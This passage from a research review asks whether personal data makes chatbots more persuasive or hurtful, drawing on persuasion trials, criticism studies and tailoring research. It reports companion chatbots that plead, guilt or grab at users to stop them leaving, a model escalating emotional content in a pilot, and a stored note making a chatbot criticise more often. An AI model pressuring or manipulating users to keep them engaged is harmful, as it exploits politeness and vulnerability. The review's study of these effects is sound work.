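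The tentative result about personal details deserves a follow-up. If people tell more to a chatbot that remembers them, it collects personal details faster, so a small effect in the first week could matter more after a year, which is longer than any of these trials lasted.

### Resistance to a model that seems to know too much

Jacob Teeny warned that personal data might also reduce a model's influence, because people may resist a stranger who knows details about their lives. Psychologists call this reactance.

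The first day of the DeepMind trial looks like an example. After that session, people in both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice (d = −0.35 in the memory group and d = −0.41 in the survey group). *Tailored to you* suggests that a chatbot may come across as presumptuous if it seems to know someone before building rapport. Willingness rose in all three groups over the following days, fastest in the survey group.

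A problem with this explanation is that the memory group's chatbot had no data about anyone on the first day, because there were no earlier sessions to summarise. But it had the same instructions on how to personalize as the survey group's chatbot, and according to a footnote in the paper, these instructions may account for the drop.

Comparing the two personalized groups supports the footnote. On day one, both groups' chatbots had the instructions, but only the survey group's had any data. Willingness to act on the advice, on a seven-point scale, was lower than in the control group by 0.34 points without data and 0.39 points with it. The data therefore added about 0.05 points to the drop, a difference chance could easily produce. The drop more likely came from something in the instructions, which included a requirement that very few replies be generic. A chatbot following that requirement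 without any information about the user might well sound presumptuous.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), an experiment on tailored explanations, found a clearer harm. In it, 407 people in the UK learned about an imaginary city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

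The assistant made the same arguments to everyone. For half the participants, it explained them with analogies and terms from the person's work, studies or hobbies, and mentioned that background openly. It used a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis, for half of the people who got these personalized explanations and half of those who didn't, which made four groups of about 100 people each. The table shows how far confidence in the experts fell in each group, so a larger number means the assistant was more persuasive.

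| Average fall in confidence (points out of 100) | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations not tailored | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Explanations tailored | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The assistant with a neutral tone and no tailoring was the most persuasive. After adjustment for differences between participants, tailoring made the neutral assistant 7.6 points less persuasive (95% interval 1.0 to 14.2). With a warm tone, tailoring seemed to add 4.1 points, but the interval runs from −2.5 to 10.7, so there may have been no gain. Averaged over both tones, tailoring had no detectable effect.

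In every group, however, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget changed their minds after talking to the assistant. So the assistant changed many decisions, but neither tailoring nor warmth detectably affected how many.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop in persuasion. Tailoring may have made it obvious that the assistant was trying to persuade people, and personal references may have seemed out of place in a neutral tone. Another possibility is that the analogies diluted the argument, since tailored answers were about 21 words longer and the extra words had no bearing on the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length, the drop in persuasion from tailoring in a neutral tone was no longer significant, though the effect of tailoring still depended on tone. They did not ask whether people found the assistant uncanny or manipulative, so the experiment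 is only indirect evidence that people resist a model that has too much information about them.

Rahman and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.4, and found that personal context made it considerably more persuasive. One difference is how the experiments used personal facts. In the stock-ranking task, a person's wish for stability was a reason to prefer one company over another. In the flood task, a person's background only supplied analogies, such as a baking analogy for a baker, and these gave the person no reason to doubt a flood engineer.

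Yazan and colleagues also describe how easily researchers can overestimate personalization. When Lin and colleagues looked back over three experiments on voters, they found that personalization was the AI's most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment with an unpersonalized control group and found no significant difference between the groups.

Finding that personal data has no detectable effect on persuasion does not imply that it has no effect on hurt. A personal remark may have more effect because it is relevant, but also irritate people because it is intrusive. These two effects may cancel out in a study of persuasion, but could add up in a study of hurt. For example, someone who rejects a chatbot's advice because it brought up their divorce has not been persuaded, but may still be upset. None of these studies tested this possibility.

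### How far the null results reach

None of the four research teams had a chatbot tease or criticise anyone, and the DeepMind researchers took steps to prevent something close to it. In a pilot with 119 people, they saw the model escalate the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. According to the paper, they did this for every group, but the prompts in its appendix include the new instruction only for the two personalized groups. Either way, the personalized chatbot was instructed to match the user's tone, avoid catastrophizing, and use personal facts subtly and only where they were relevant, and a commercial chatbot may be less tactful.

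The trial could also have missed moderate effects. The researchers planned for 380 people per group, for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.30, but analysed about 330. For regret in the survey group, the data are compatible with both no effect and an increase of nearly d = 0.3. That increase would be about as large as the extra movement towards the AI's ranking that personal context produced in the stock-ranking experiment. Sample size is a weaker objection to the study by Kirk and colleagues, which had about a thousand people with chat history and a thousand without.

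A more serious problem is that all these results are averages. Suppose that teasing based on personal data adds 3 points of hurt, on a scale from 0 to 10, for two users in every hundred, and nothing for the rest. The average then rises by 0.06 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the effect size is d = 0.03, which a trial of a thousand people would be very unlikely to detect. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, two in a hundred is millions of people, and they would probably include many of the most vulnerable.

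The steering-vector trial shows that averages can hide differences between people. Kirk and colleagues tracked how each participant's liking for the chatbot changed over the month, and how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. In 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. They counted any rise or fall, so this is not a diagnosis. Warm models produced about one more case of this pattern for every 23 people than cold models did. People who discussed emotional topics with a warm model had about one more case for every 11 people than those who discussed politics with a cold model. The researchers tested the effects of warmth and topic but not chat history, so it is unknown whether memory adds to the number of cases.

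The same trial includes something close to a mild slight, a cool goodbye from a chatbot. At the end, participants could choose whether to say goodbye to their chatbot, and then rated how the goodbye had affected their feelings towards it. With the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

Finally, these studies have little bearing on whether personal data makes a model criticise more often. The researchers set the model's task, either arguing a position or giving advice, and then measured how people responded. In everyday use, stored data can have this effect, as a single saved note did with Claude Opus 4.7.

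## Whether findings about persuasion carry over to hurt

Findings about persuasion may not carry over to hurt. To change someone's vote or choice of investment, a chatbot has to overcome disagreement, usually by giving reasons, but a hurtful remark may only have to mention something the person already fears. For example, "You never finish anything" can upset someone who worries about that, even without evidence.

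Personal data might matter more for hurt than for persuasion, because teasing relies on little except facts about its target. But it might also matter less, because listeners can connect a vague remark to a private worry that the speaker knew nothing about.

Psychologists have studied how people react to teasing, criticism and emotional pressure from each other and, more recently, from chatbots. They have rarely tried to isolate the effect of what the speaker knows about the listener. Most of their studies include only two of the four conditions needed to measure a change in potency.

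### Teasing depends on knowing the target

Teasing mixes aggression with play. *Just kidding* (Eckert, Winkler and Cartmill, 2020) reviews how it works in infants and apes as well as in adults. Both sides may enjoy a mostly playful tease and end up closer, but the target may take a mostly aggressive one as hostility or bullying, and it can permanently damage the relationship.

Playful teasing is ambiguous, so both people have to infer, to some extent, what the other is thinking. The teaser has to predict how the target will react, and the target has to recognise the friendly intention behind the mildly abrasive part. Even infants can do a simple form of this. From about eight months, some hold out a toy to a parent and snatch it back as the parent reaches for it, smiling and watching the parent's face. They rarely repeat an act that caused distress. A chatbot that teases by text cannot see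 the user's face, and a user who is hurt may simply stop typing.

Eckert and colleagues open with a remark by Daniel Stern that people can tease only if they guess correctly what is in others' minds and "make them suffer or laugh because of your knowing". On this account, knowledge of the target makes both good and cruel teases possible. Personal data could then change how much reactions vary without changing the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generic tease scores 2 out of 10 for hurt with everyone, while a personal tease scores 0 with three people in four, who find it funny, and 8 with the fourth. Both teases average 2, but only the personal one badly hurts anyone.

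Reactions to Comment Robert, the Weibo chatbot that replies to posts uninvited, vary in this way. Chen and colleagues used software to score the mood of each user's original post, Robert's reply and what the user wrote afterwards. Many users who started out sad or frustrated were more positive after the reply, and some gave Robert affectionate nicknames such as "little radish head". Others started out cheerful and ended up angry, sometimes after a reply the software classed as positive.

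Robert could provoke users without a long history of their data. The joke about tour dates "marked 'sold out'" used only one fact, the user's hope for a ticket, which the user had just posted. Chen and colleagues suggest that such replies hurt more because the chatbot seems socially aware but emotionally indifferent. This is their untested interpretation of the screenshots, but it is plausible. If it's right, a chatbot with a good memory could hurt users more by seeming even more aware.

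*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that recommended films using aggressive, friendly or self-mocking humour, to a serious version, or to a control. The experiment varied the type of humour but not the personal data behind the jokes. The evidence on AI teasing and personal data still consists mostly of anecdotes, such as Schwartz's roast, and complaints from people who chose to send them in.

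### Criticism that fits what people think of themselves

*How negative self-views may interfere with building positive relationships* (van Schie, Whiting and Grenyer, 2024) reports an experiment suggesting that criticism hurts less when it is true.

The researchers interviewed 43 Australian students about personal matters and moral dilemmas, and falsely told them that a panel of three experts would listen to the recording and choose words to describe them. Every student got the same 45 words, of which 15 were positive (such as "kind"), 15 fairly neutral ("practical") and 15 negative ("boring"). The students had already rated how well each word applied to them, from 1 to 8. After getting each word, they rated their mood on a nine-point scale.

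Negative words lowered students' mood, but less so when the students thought the words applied to them. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of fit was associated with a mood 0.26 points better for neutral words and 0.38 points better for negative ones. So a student who had rated "boring" 6 for fit would feel about one and a half points better on hearing it than a student who had rated it 2.

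A common explanation is that people like having their view of themselves confirmed, even when it is unflattering. This could be why Schwartz was amused by jokes about habits he already recognised. If personal data mainly makes a chatbot's criticism more accurate, it might even make the criticism easier to take.

The protection was weaker for students who thought badly of themselves in general. Words that fitted improved their mood less, and their mood was also lower after praise. The exact figures may not apply to other people, because the researchers recruited students with moderate to high levels of traits linked to borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves an unstable and negative sense of self. But the direction of the effect is worrying, because people with a low opinion of themselves are among the people a chatbot's criticism is most likely to harm.

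What people admit about themselves also differs from what they fear. Someone may cheerfully agree that they are stubborn but dread being thought boring. They would rate "stubborn" high for fit, but "boring" would hurt. Van Schie and her co-authors measured fit but not dread, and a chatbot with access to someone's private conversations may have evidence of both. A single adjective is also easier to shrug off than a list of projects one has abandoned.

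Some people find criticism personal even when it isn't. In *The path from schizotypy to depression and aggression*, Premkumar, Kuipers and Kumari (2020) played the same 40 criticisms to 104 healthy adults, most of them young. The criticisms were of the kind a close relative might make, but were recorded by two psychology students. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they related to each one. Those with more symptoms of depression related to the criticisms more strongly (a standardised coefficient of 0.37, where 0 would mean no connection).

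This is close to a pure reception effect, since the recordings contained no information about anyone. Premkumar and colleagues asked about relevance rather than hurt, and their data can't show whether low mood makes criticism seem relevant or a history of criticism lowers mood. Still, the result complicates comparisons with a control group that gets no personal context. If a depressed user already hears generic criticism as personal, adding real personal data may increase the hurt less for that user than for a cheerful one, though the depressed user could still be hurt more in both conditions.

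### Closeness to a speaker and what the speaker knows

The people who know us best are usually those closest to us, so studies of criticism from family and partners tend to mix up how well the critic knows someone with how close the two are. With a chatbot, the two can be separate, because it may have years of someone's private history without the person feeling close to it. In *Tailored to you*, personal data made hardly any difference to closeness.

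The most realistic criticism in this research came from participants' own mothers. For *Affective and Neural Reactivity to Criticism*, Hooley, Siegle and Gruber (2012) telephoned the mothers of 33 women and asked them to record 30-second remarks. Each remark began with the daughter's name and "one thing that really bothers me about you is", and the mothers chose the rest. The daughters later heard two of the remarks in a brain scanner.

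Such remarks resemble mild AI outputs. An ordinary content filter would probably pass most of them, and they draw on a lifetime of knowledge. The women's average score for negative mood, on a scale from 10 to 50, rose from 13.4 to 15.8 after they heard the remarks. Their average ratings of how upsetting the remarks were fell between 5 and 6 out of 10.

This is a noticeable effect from a minute of criticism, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. No group heard a stranger read the same words, or heard their own mother make a generic complaint. The rise could reflect the mother's knowledge of her daughter, the closeness of their relationship, the sound of her voice or discomfort in the scanner. Of the four cells, the experiment covers only criticism with personal context, and it compares that with the woman's mood beforehand instead of with a neutral message.

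Women who had rated their mothers as more critical in general found the remarks much more familiar (8.1 out of 10, against 5.6 for the other women), but they weren't detectably more or less upset. This is relevant to chatbots that repeat themselves. In brain scans of 26 of the women, those with more critical mothers had a stronger and longer response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional reactions, and a weaker response in a region that helps to regulate emotion. Brain activity doesn't measure suffering, but this difference is a reason not to rely entirely on asking people how upset they are.

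Hooley and colleagues also explain why steady, ordinary criticism may matter over time. In earlier research, depressed patients who rated their spouses as more critical, on a scale from 1 to 10, were more likely to relapse in the following nine months. This is a correlation, so it can't establish that the criticism caused the relapses. Researchers could ask people to rate a chatbot on the same scale.

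*Negative emotional reactions to criticism* (Neoh, Teng and colleagues, 2022) has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its 178 participants, young adults in Singapore, read four stories of about 120 words each in which someone criticised them. The researchers rotated the critic's identity, so the same words came from a mother for one participant and a supervisor for another. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how hurt they would feel and how far they would distance themselves from the critic.

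| Critic | Average hurt (1 to 5) | Average distancing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic partner | 3.31 | 2.46 |
| Supervisor | 3.17 | 3.07 |
| Father | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Mother | 2.94 | 2.33 |

The differences in hurt could have been due to chance (P = 0.07), but people said they would distance themselves more from a supervisor than from anyone else. Evidently, two people can be about equally hurt and respond very differently. A company that judged hurt by whether users left would therefore miss the hurt users who stay.

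Because the wording didn't depend on the critic, the experiment tests only how people receive criticism. It suggests that closeness by itself adds little to hurt, although the researchers assumed that parents and partners were close and didn't measure it. Neoh and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that relatives' extensive knowledge of each other makes them "particularly skilled at hurting one another". The experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of such knowledge, because the researchers wrote the mothers' words, whereas a real mother can use what she knows to choose her own.

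Perceived intent and repetition could matter as much as what a chatbot knows about someone. Research suggests that people tend to be more hurt by a remark they think was intentional, particularly when it comes from someone who doesn't usually hurt them. Many users may not think a chatbot intends anything, so its remarks would hurt less, unless a reference to the user's past made them look deliberate. The evidence on repetition conflicts. Repeated criticism may make people more sensitive to it, or they may develop what some researchers call "emotional calluses". So if a saved note makes a chatbot criticise someone more often, as happened with Claude Opus 4.7, total hurt could rise faster or more slowly than the number of criticisms.

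The experiment that comes closest to covering all four cells measured brain responses instead of hurt. Helming, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses*, had 40 people record a video introduction and rate themselves on 180 adjectives. About a week later, they saw ratings that supposedly came from six other people. Four of these people had supposedly watched the participant's video, and the other two were supposedly rating someone else. Half of the six gave ratings more flattering than the participant's own, and half less flattering. Scalp electrodes recorded the brain's response to each rating.

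The researchers analysed five components of this response. Three differed depending on whether the rating was about the participant, and psychologists associate two of those with attention and with evaluating what something means. But this difference didn't depend on whether the rating was flattering for any of the five components. Relevance seemed to make people pay more attention to good and bad news alike. If hurt worked the same way, personal context would raise the scores for neutral messages and teases by the same amount, and potency wouldn't change.

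A sample of 40 people is small for that conclusion, because detecting that one difference is larger than another takes a much bigger sample than detecting a single difference. Seventeen of the participants also told the researchers afterwards that they had doubted the ratings were real. The researchers didn't ask about mood. They compared remarks by whom they were about, not by how much the speaker knew about that person, and a user who gets a generic tease from a chatbot still knows it is aimed at them.

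### Stress scripts written from a person's own life

Addiction researchers use personal information much more directly. To study whether stress makes people crave alcohol or drugs, many use individualized stress scripts, because people find different things stressful. Thomas, Bacon and colleagues (2012) describe these scripts in *Clinical Laboratory Stressors Used to Study Alcohol–Stress Relationships*.

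The participant first describes a stressful situation from their own life and a situation that wasn't stressful. The researchers turn each description into a script and record it. In the laboratory, the participant listens to the recordings and imagines each situation "as if it were happening right now". An invented example of how a script might begin is "You are standing in the hall with the bank's letter in your hand, and you can hear your wife coming down the stairs." The researchers then compare the effects of the two scripts.

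The stressful scripts reliably increase negative emotions and, to a lesser degree, heart activity and stress hormones. In people dependent on alcohol, they also increase craving, and those with the strongest cravings after a stressful script tended to relapse sooner after leaving hospital. So a few sentences built from someone's own account can change how they feel within minutes, even if they contain no insult. This is the nearest laboratory parallel to a chatbot that brings up a user's debts.

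The parallel is limited because studies usually compare a stressful personal script with a calmer personal one. This comparison shows that painful memories cause distress, but it can't show that a personal script hurts more than a standard one. To test that, researchers would need some participants to hear a stressful script from another person's life.

A rough comparison with standardised methods gives no reason to assume that personal content always has the stronger effect. In the Trier Social Stress Test, participants do a mock job interview in front of people trained to keep blank faces, then do mental arithmetic aloud, starting again after every mistake. The interviewers need no private information about the participants. According to Thomas and colleagues, the stress hormone cortisol generally rises to between two and four times its starting level. The comparison is uneven because one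 method uses live humiliation and the other a recording, but it shows that people can cause a lot of stress by doing something that would bother almost anyone.

Stress scripts are also not mild. They may describe a real trauma, which participants have agreed to relive, so the strength of a script can't be used to estimate the strength of a joke about unfinished hobbies. The scripts are more relevant to reminders. A chatbot that mentions a dead parent while helping to plan a holiday may call up the same kind of memory, even though it hasn't teased or criticised anyone.

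### Pressure from chatbots

The evidence that findings about human speakers carry over to machines is stronger for pressure than for criticism or teasing. Researchers have randomly assigned people to live conversations with a chatbot that pressured them, and asked how they felt. The evidence on criticism by machines comes largely from situations people were asked to imagine, and the evidence on teasing from complaints people volunteered.

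The main source, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), examines what happens when users say goodbye to companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or characters. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The chatbots suggested that the user was leaving too soon, pleaded for company, hinted at a secret or ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, a wellbeing product called Flourish, did none of this in its 200 conversations.

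The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the chatbots had hardly any personal context beyond four messages of small talk. A message like "You're leaving already?" works without personal data.

In the experiment that followed, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot named Jessie and then sent a goodbye message. The chatbot answered with one of six fixed lines, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye in an imagined app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from both experiments. Its third column covers 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after one of the manipulative lines.

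| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Replied negatively, among those who wrote back | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 15.9 | not coded | 45.6 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 4.1% | 43.0 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63.3 | 32.6% | 73.8 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55.1 | 10.9% | 60.2 |
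| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 6.4% | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 20.8% | 70.0 |

Of the five manipulative lines, the one that kept people longest annoyed them least. The plea "I need you!" kept people for the shortest time but was the second most off-putting. Five lines are too few to establish a general rule, and the last column comes from different people. But the lines aren't in even roughly the same order across the columns, so influence and bad feeling don't always rise together. An effect size from a persuasion experiment therefore can't substitute for a measured effect on hurt.

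Participants also rated their anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment just after the chatbot's reply. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to test which feelings could explain the extra engagement. Curiosity explained why the line about one more thing worked. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after each of the five lines, because some of them stayed to tell the chatbot off. A company that measured success by counting messages would have counted these angry replies too. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement.

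People were often polite to the chatbot, as if it had feelings. In the coded conversations, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 42.8% answered courteously. After several pleas, one person told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." Pressure between people works partly because they try to be polite, and the same seems to be true of pressure from a machine.

The result for guilt may not hold for a companion that someone has used for a year. The researchers had expected guilt to play little part in a single short conversation, because it usually arises in established relationships. They did compare 5-minute and 15-minute conversations with the chatbot, in a study of 1,160 people, and found no difference. But they tested only the line about one more thing, which relies on curiosity, and ten extra minutes of chat is a poor substitute for a stored history. Personal data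 could therefore add little to a hook based on curiosity but a great deal to an appeal to guilt, such as "After everything you told me about your father leaving?"

Some of the strongest reactions did not depend on the chatbot having personal data. After the first experiment, participants discussed their experiences on Reddit. One said that the chatbot resembled some former "friends". Another said it was like a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if the participant left her. The chatbot had no information about either history, but those histories made its stock sentence painful. A chatbot with that history on file could have avoided the sentence, or an app designed to keep people talking could have used it more often.

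### Blunt and useful criticism from a machine

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested how people respond to correction from a chatbot. They asked 158 Americans to imagine a situation and a plan that went against good advice, such as a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Participants told the chatbot the plan, and it tried to change their minds in one of three styles. The direct version told people what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third let a criticism slip and then corrected itself, as in "Um, so you're planning to skip all those healthy... options".

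Direct wording made people angrier than polite wording (d = 0.70) and made them feel more strongly that the chatbot was threatening their freedom to choose (d = 0.77). Here too, the message people disliked more was rated less persuasive, at 2.62 compared with 3.44 for the polite version.

The slips are the closest thing in the experiment to teasing. Some participants found them funny, and the slips surprised people more than the polite version did. But they caused about as much anger as the direct version, and more guilt than the polite one (d = 0.38).

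Half of the situations concerned the imagined person's own diet, sleep or money, and half concerned social issues such as saving water. The personal ones produced slightly more guilt (d = 0.27) but no detectable difference in anger. When the chatbot was direct, people were less angry about the personal situations, but that difference could be chance. So a personal subject may change which unpleasant feeling people have more than how bad they feel overall. However, Cox and colleagues used a fictional character's diagnosis and dinner rather than anyone's own data, so their result can't show how a person with high blood pressure would take the same remark.

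Criticism can also be unpleasant and still leave someone better off. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) had 94 novice counsellors practise on patients simulated by a language model. A randomly chosen group also got AI feedback on each reply. The feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses, gave reasons and suggested better wording. This group improved at reflecting back what a patient had said and at asking questions. The counsellors who only practised became less empathetic, and by the end the group with feedback was well ahead on empathy (d = 0.72).

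This feedback was personal only in that it dealt with sentences the trainee had just written. It needed no information about the trainee's life. Louie and colleagues measured skill and confidence, and did not set out to measure hurt. But their result points to a weakness in experiments that measure only hurt. If personal data makes a chatbot's criticism more useful as well as more painful, those experiments will miss the benefit.

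## Whether more data matters, or only the right data

If personal data does make a tease or a criticism hurt more, it is still unclear how much data that takes. Two years of chats might do far more harm than two weeks, or a single fact might do as much as either. Most experiments can't settle this, because they compare a model with personal data to one without it. *Tailored to you* acknowledges that its conclusions could change with a very different volume, breadth or type of data.

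### Four shapes for the curve

A dose-response curve for personal data could plausibly take four shapes. Potency could grow steadily, with each extra fact adding about as much as the one before. It could level off early, with the first fact or two adding nearly all of it. It could jump when the model gets one sensitive fact, such as a recent redundancy, while most other facts add nothing. Or it could rise at first and then fall because the model seems intrusive. The table gives invented figures for one user, in points of hurt that a tease adds over a neutral message.

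| Shape | No facts | 1 fact | 5 facts | 10 facts | 20 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Early levelling-off | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Jump at the eighth fact | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rise, then fall | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

An experiment that compared no personal facts with twenty couldn't tell whether the effect grows steadily, levels off or jumps at some point, because it would find a rise in all three cases. Adding a group with one fact would help, because if the effect levels off, that group should already be close to the maximum. If the effect rose and then fell, as attachment did when Kirk and colleagues made their chatbot warmer, the same comparison would show only the drop.

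A jump is easy to mistake for steady growth. Suppose that one fact in twenty is sensitive for each person, and that researchers choose at random which facts to give the model. With $k$ facts, the chance that the sensitive one is among them is $k/20$, and potency is 2 points higher when it is. The average over many people is then

$$\text{average potency} = 1 + 2 \times \frac{k}{20}$$

For one, five, ten and twenty facts, this gives 1.1, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. Steady growth would produce the same figures, although nobody's hurt grew steadily. To see the jump, researchers would have to look at individual scores or choose when to add the sensitive fact.

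Potency can fall even when both messages make people more uncomfortable. If twenty facts raise the discomfort score from 1.0 to 4.0 for the neutral message and from 2.0 to 4.6 for the tease, potency, the difference between the two scores, falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

### Choosing messages by one trait or by several

The best evidence that more data soon stops helping comes from politics. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) showed video ads about a US citizenship bill or universal basic income to thousands of people, as part of an experiment with more than 23,000 participants. They used the results to train software to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. In a second phase, with over 5,000 people, the software chose ads using one to four traits, such as ideology, age and moral values. According to MIT News' *Study*, ads chosen by one trait could be 70% more persuasive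 than the ad that worked best across the whole population. Using more traits did not make the ads more persuasive, and the benefit of targeting varied a lot between the two policies.

But the software could only pick from a stock of finished ads, so a fourth trait would be useless if no ad suited people with that combination of traits. A chatbot writes a new sentence for each person, so it could in principle use more traits.

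Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, removed that limit. GPT-4 wrote each participant a new argument of about 200 words on one of four political issues. The researchers randomly varied whether GPT-4 had one, three, five, seven or nine facts about the reader, from a list of ten that included age, occupation, religion and party. Each extra fact added 0.13 percentage points of persuasion on average, which could easily be chance (P = 0.20), and arguments based on nine facts were not detectably more persuasive than those based on one.

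This is probably the most direct test of amount so far, and the effect seems to level off as facts are added. But the P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to +0.33 points per fact. Going from one fact to nine could therefore have reduced the effect by about half a point or increased it by about two and a half, when the average effect of these messages was only 4.8 points. The study could have missed a slow, steady increase, even with about 5,500 people in the groups that got accurate facts.

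The experiment was also unlikely to find a jump or a fall because it used facts that people routinely give to survey companies, and GPT-4 was told not to mention them openly. Its results may not apply to a chatbot that explicitly mentions a user's debts.

One result suggests that targeting improves more steadily as more data is added. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimates how much a campaign could shift people towards efficient light bulbs by matching each person's message to their traits. Using the ten most influential traits improved the bulbs' average energy intensity by 0.01 over the best single message (1.86 against 1.87, where lower is better). Using twenty improved it by 0.04 (1.84 against 1.88). Oddly, the ten weaker traits added more than the ten stronger ones. These figures are also estimates from a statistical model of how a campaign would perform,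 so they are weaker evidence than the political experiments.

### What health researchers found

Health researchers have used computers to tailor messages since at least the 1990s, to get people to exercise, eat better or go for screening. *Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled 57 studies of printed messages, with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between tailoring and changes in behaviour was 0.074, or a Cohen's d of about 0.15.

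*Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* (Sainsbury, Walburn and colleagues, 2020) reports that both the number and the kind of variables made a difference. Programmes tailored to four or five psychological factors, such as confidence or social support, had larger effects than those tailored to three or fewer. The most effective combined psychological factors, current behaviour and demographics, though leaving out demographics made no significant difference. Messages tailored to how at risk people felt had weaker effects, so a variable can be relevant to a person's health and still be a poor choice for tailoring.

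The effect seems to grow with the number of variables, up to a handful of well-chosen ones. But as Sainsbury and colleagues point out, programmes with more variables also tended to give longer and richer feedback, which might have helped anyone who received it. A similar problem would arise if a chatbot's personal jokes were longer than its generic ones.

How recent the data is may also matter. In one of the reviews that Sainsbury and colleagues discuss, programmes that reassessed people along the way did better than those that used a single questionnaire, and only the reassessing programmes had lasting effects. Another review, of web programmes, found no such advantage.

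Tailored messages usually work slightly better than generic ones. Latimer, Brawley and Bassett (2010), in *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, found that people exercised more after tailored messages than after a control message in 10 of 12 studies. They counted a study as a success if tailoring helped at any one follow-up, which is a lenient standard. In all 12 studies, the tailoring started from one variable, the person's readiness to become more active.

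*Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (Hao, Goetze and colleagues, 2023), a later review, covered people with or at risk of long-term illnesses. Tailored messages increased activity by 0.16 compared with general health information and by 0.29 compared with no message, on a scale nearly identical to d. Hao and colleagues found no strong evidence that any tailoring strategy worked best, but they had at most ten studies in each comparison.

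Further tailoring a programme that is already tailored may bring little benefit. Haug, Boumparis and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Mobile Phone–Based Life-Skills Training Program for Addiction Prevention*, gave 890 Swiss students either an already tailored text-message course or an improved version. The improved version had extra reminders, simpler language and more material for students whose families came from non-German-speaking countries. Students completed on average 12.6 of 38 activities with it and 12.5 with the original, and the two groups' drinking, smoking and cannabis use didn't detectably differ six months later. The changes were fairly minor, and few students used these substances, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

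### Five percent of a chat history

Unlike the answers to a health questionnaire, most of what a chatbot remembers about a user has nothing to do with the current request. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) tested how much of a long chat history a model needs. They used 180 questions about invented users. For each, a model read some or all of the user's history and a new request, then had to choose which of four replies best suited the user.

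Their software shortened a history by splitting it into sentences and keeping those closest in meaning to the request. The table shows how often two models picked the right reply.

| What the model read | Share of the history | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| The first half | 50% | 36.1% | 48.3% |
| Everything | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| The top-ranked sentences | about 1% | 37.2% | 46.7% |
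| More of the top-ranked sentences | about 5% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Only the passage that reveals the preference | about 1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did exactly as well with 5% of the text as with all of it, and GPT-5.6-terra did nearly as well. Both scored 15.6 points higher with only the relevant passage than with the full history, so the irrelevant text lowered their scores.

The number of stored words is therefore a poor measure of the dose of personal data. The top-ranked 1% of a history helped the models about as much as the entire first half, which was about forty times longer. Even two excerpts of equal length can differ in usefulness, because the software found the relevant passage for only 61% of the questions when it kept 5% of the text. A company could raise the dose in its chatbot's replies by improving this search, without storing anything new.

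The search could also include a preference but leave out the user's request to forget it. Because of this, on questions involving such requests, the models scored 16.7 points lower with the shortened history than with the full one. A chatbot with this fault might joke about a subject the user had asked it to drop. Hayashi and Shin had only 30 questions of this kind, and their models chose between finished replies rather than writing their own.

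A fact can also match the words of a request and still be unwelcome. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions objected when the companion returned to experiences they considered resolved, or brought personal matters into an unrelated task. One had started a new conversation to leave a personal issue behind. But users also said they were frustrated when a companion failed to use what they had told it, so they didn't simply want less memory.

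### Sensitive and surprising facts

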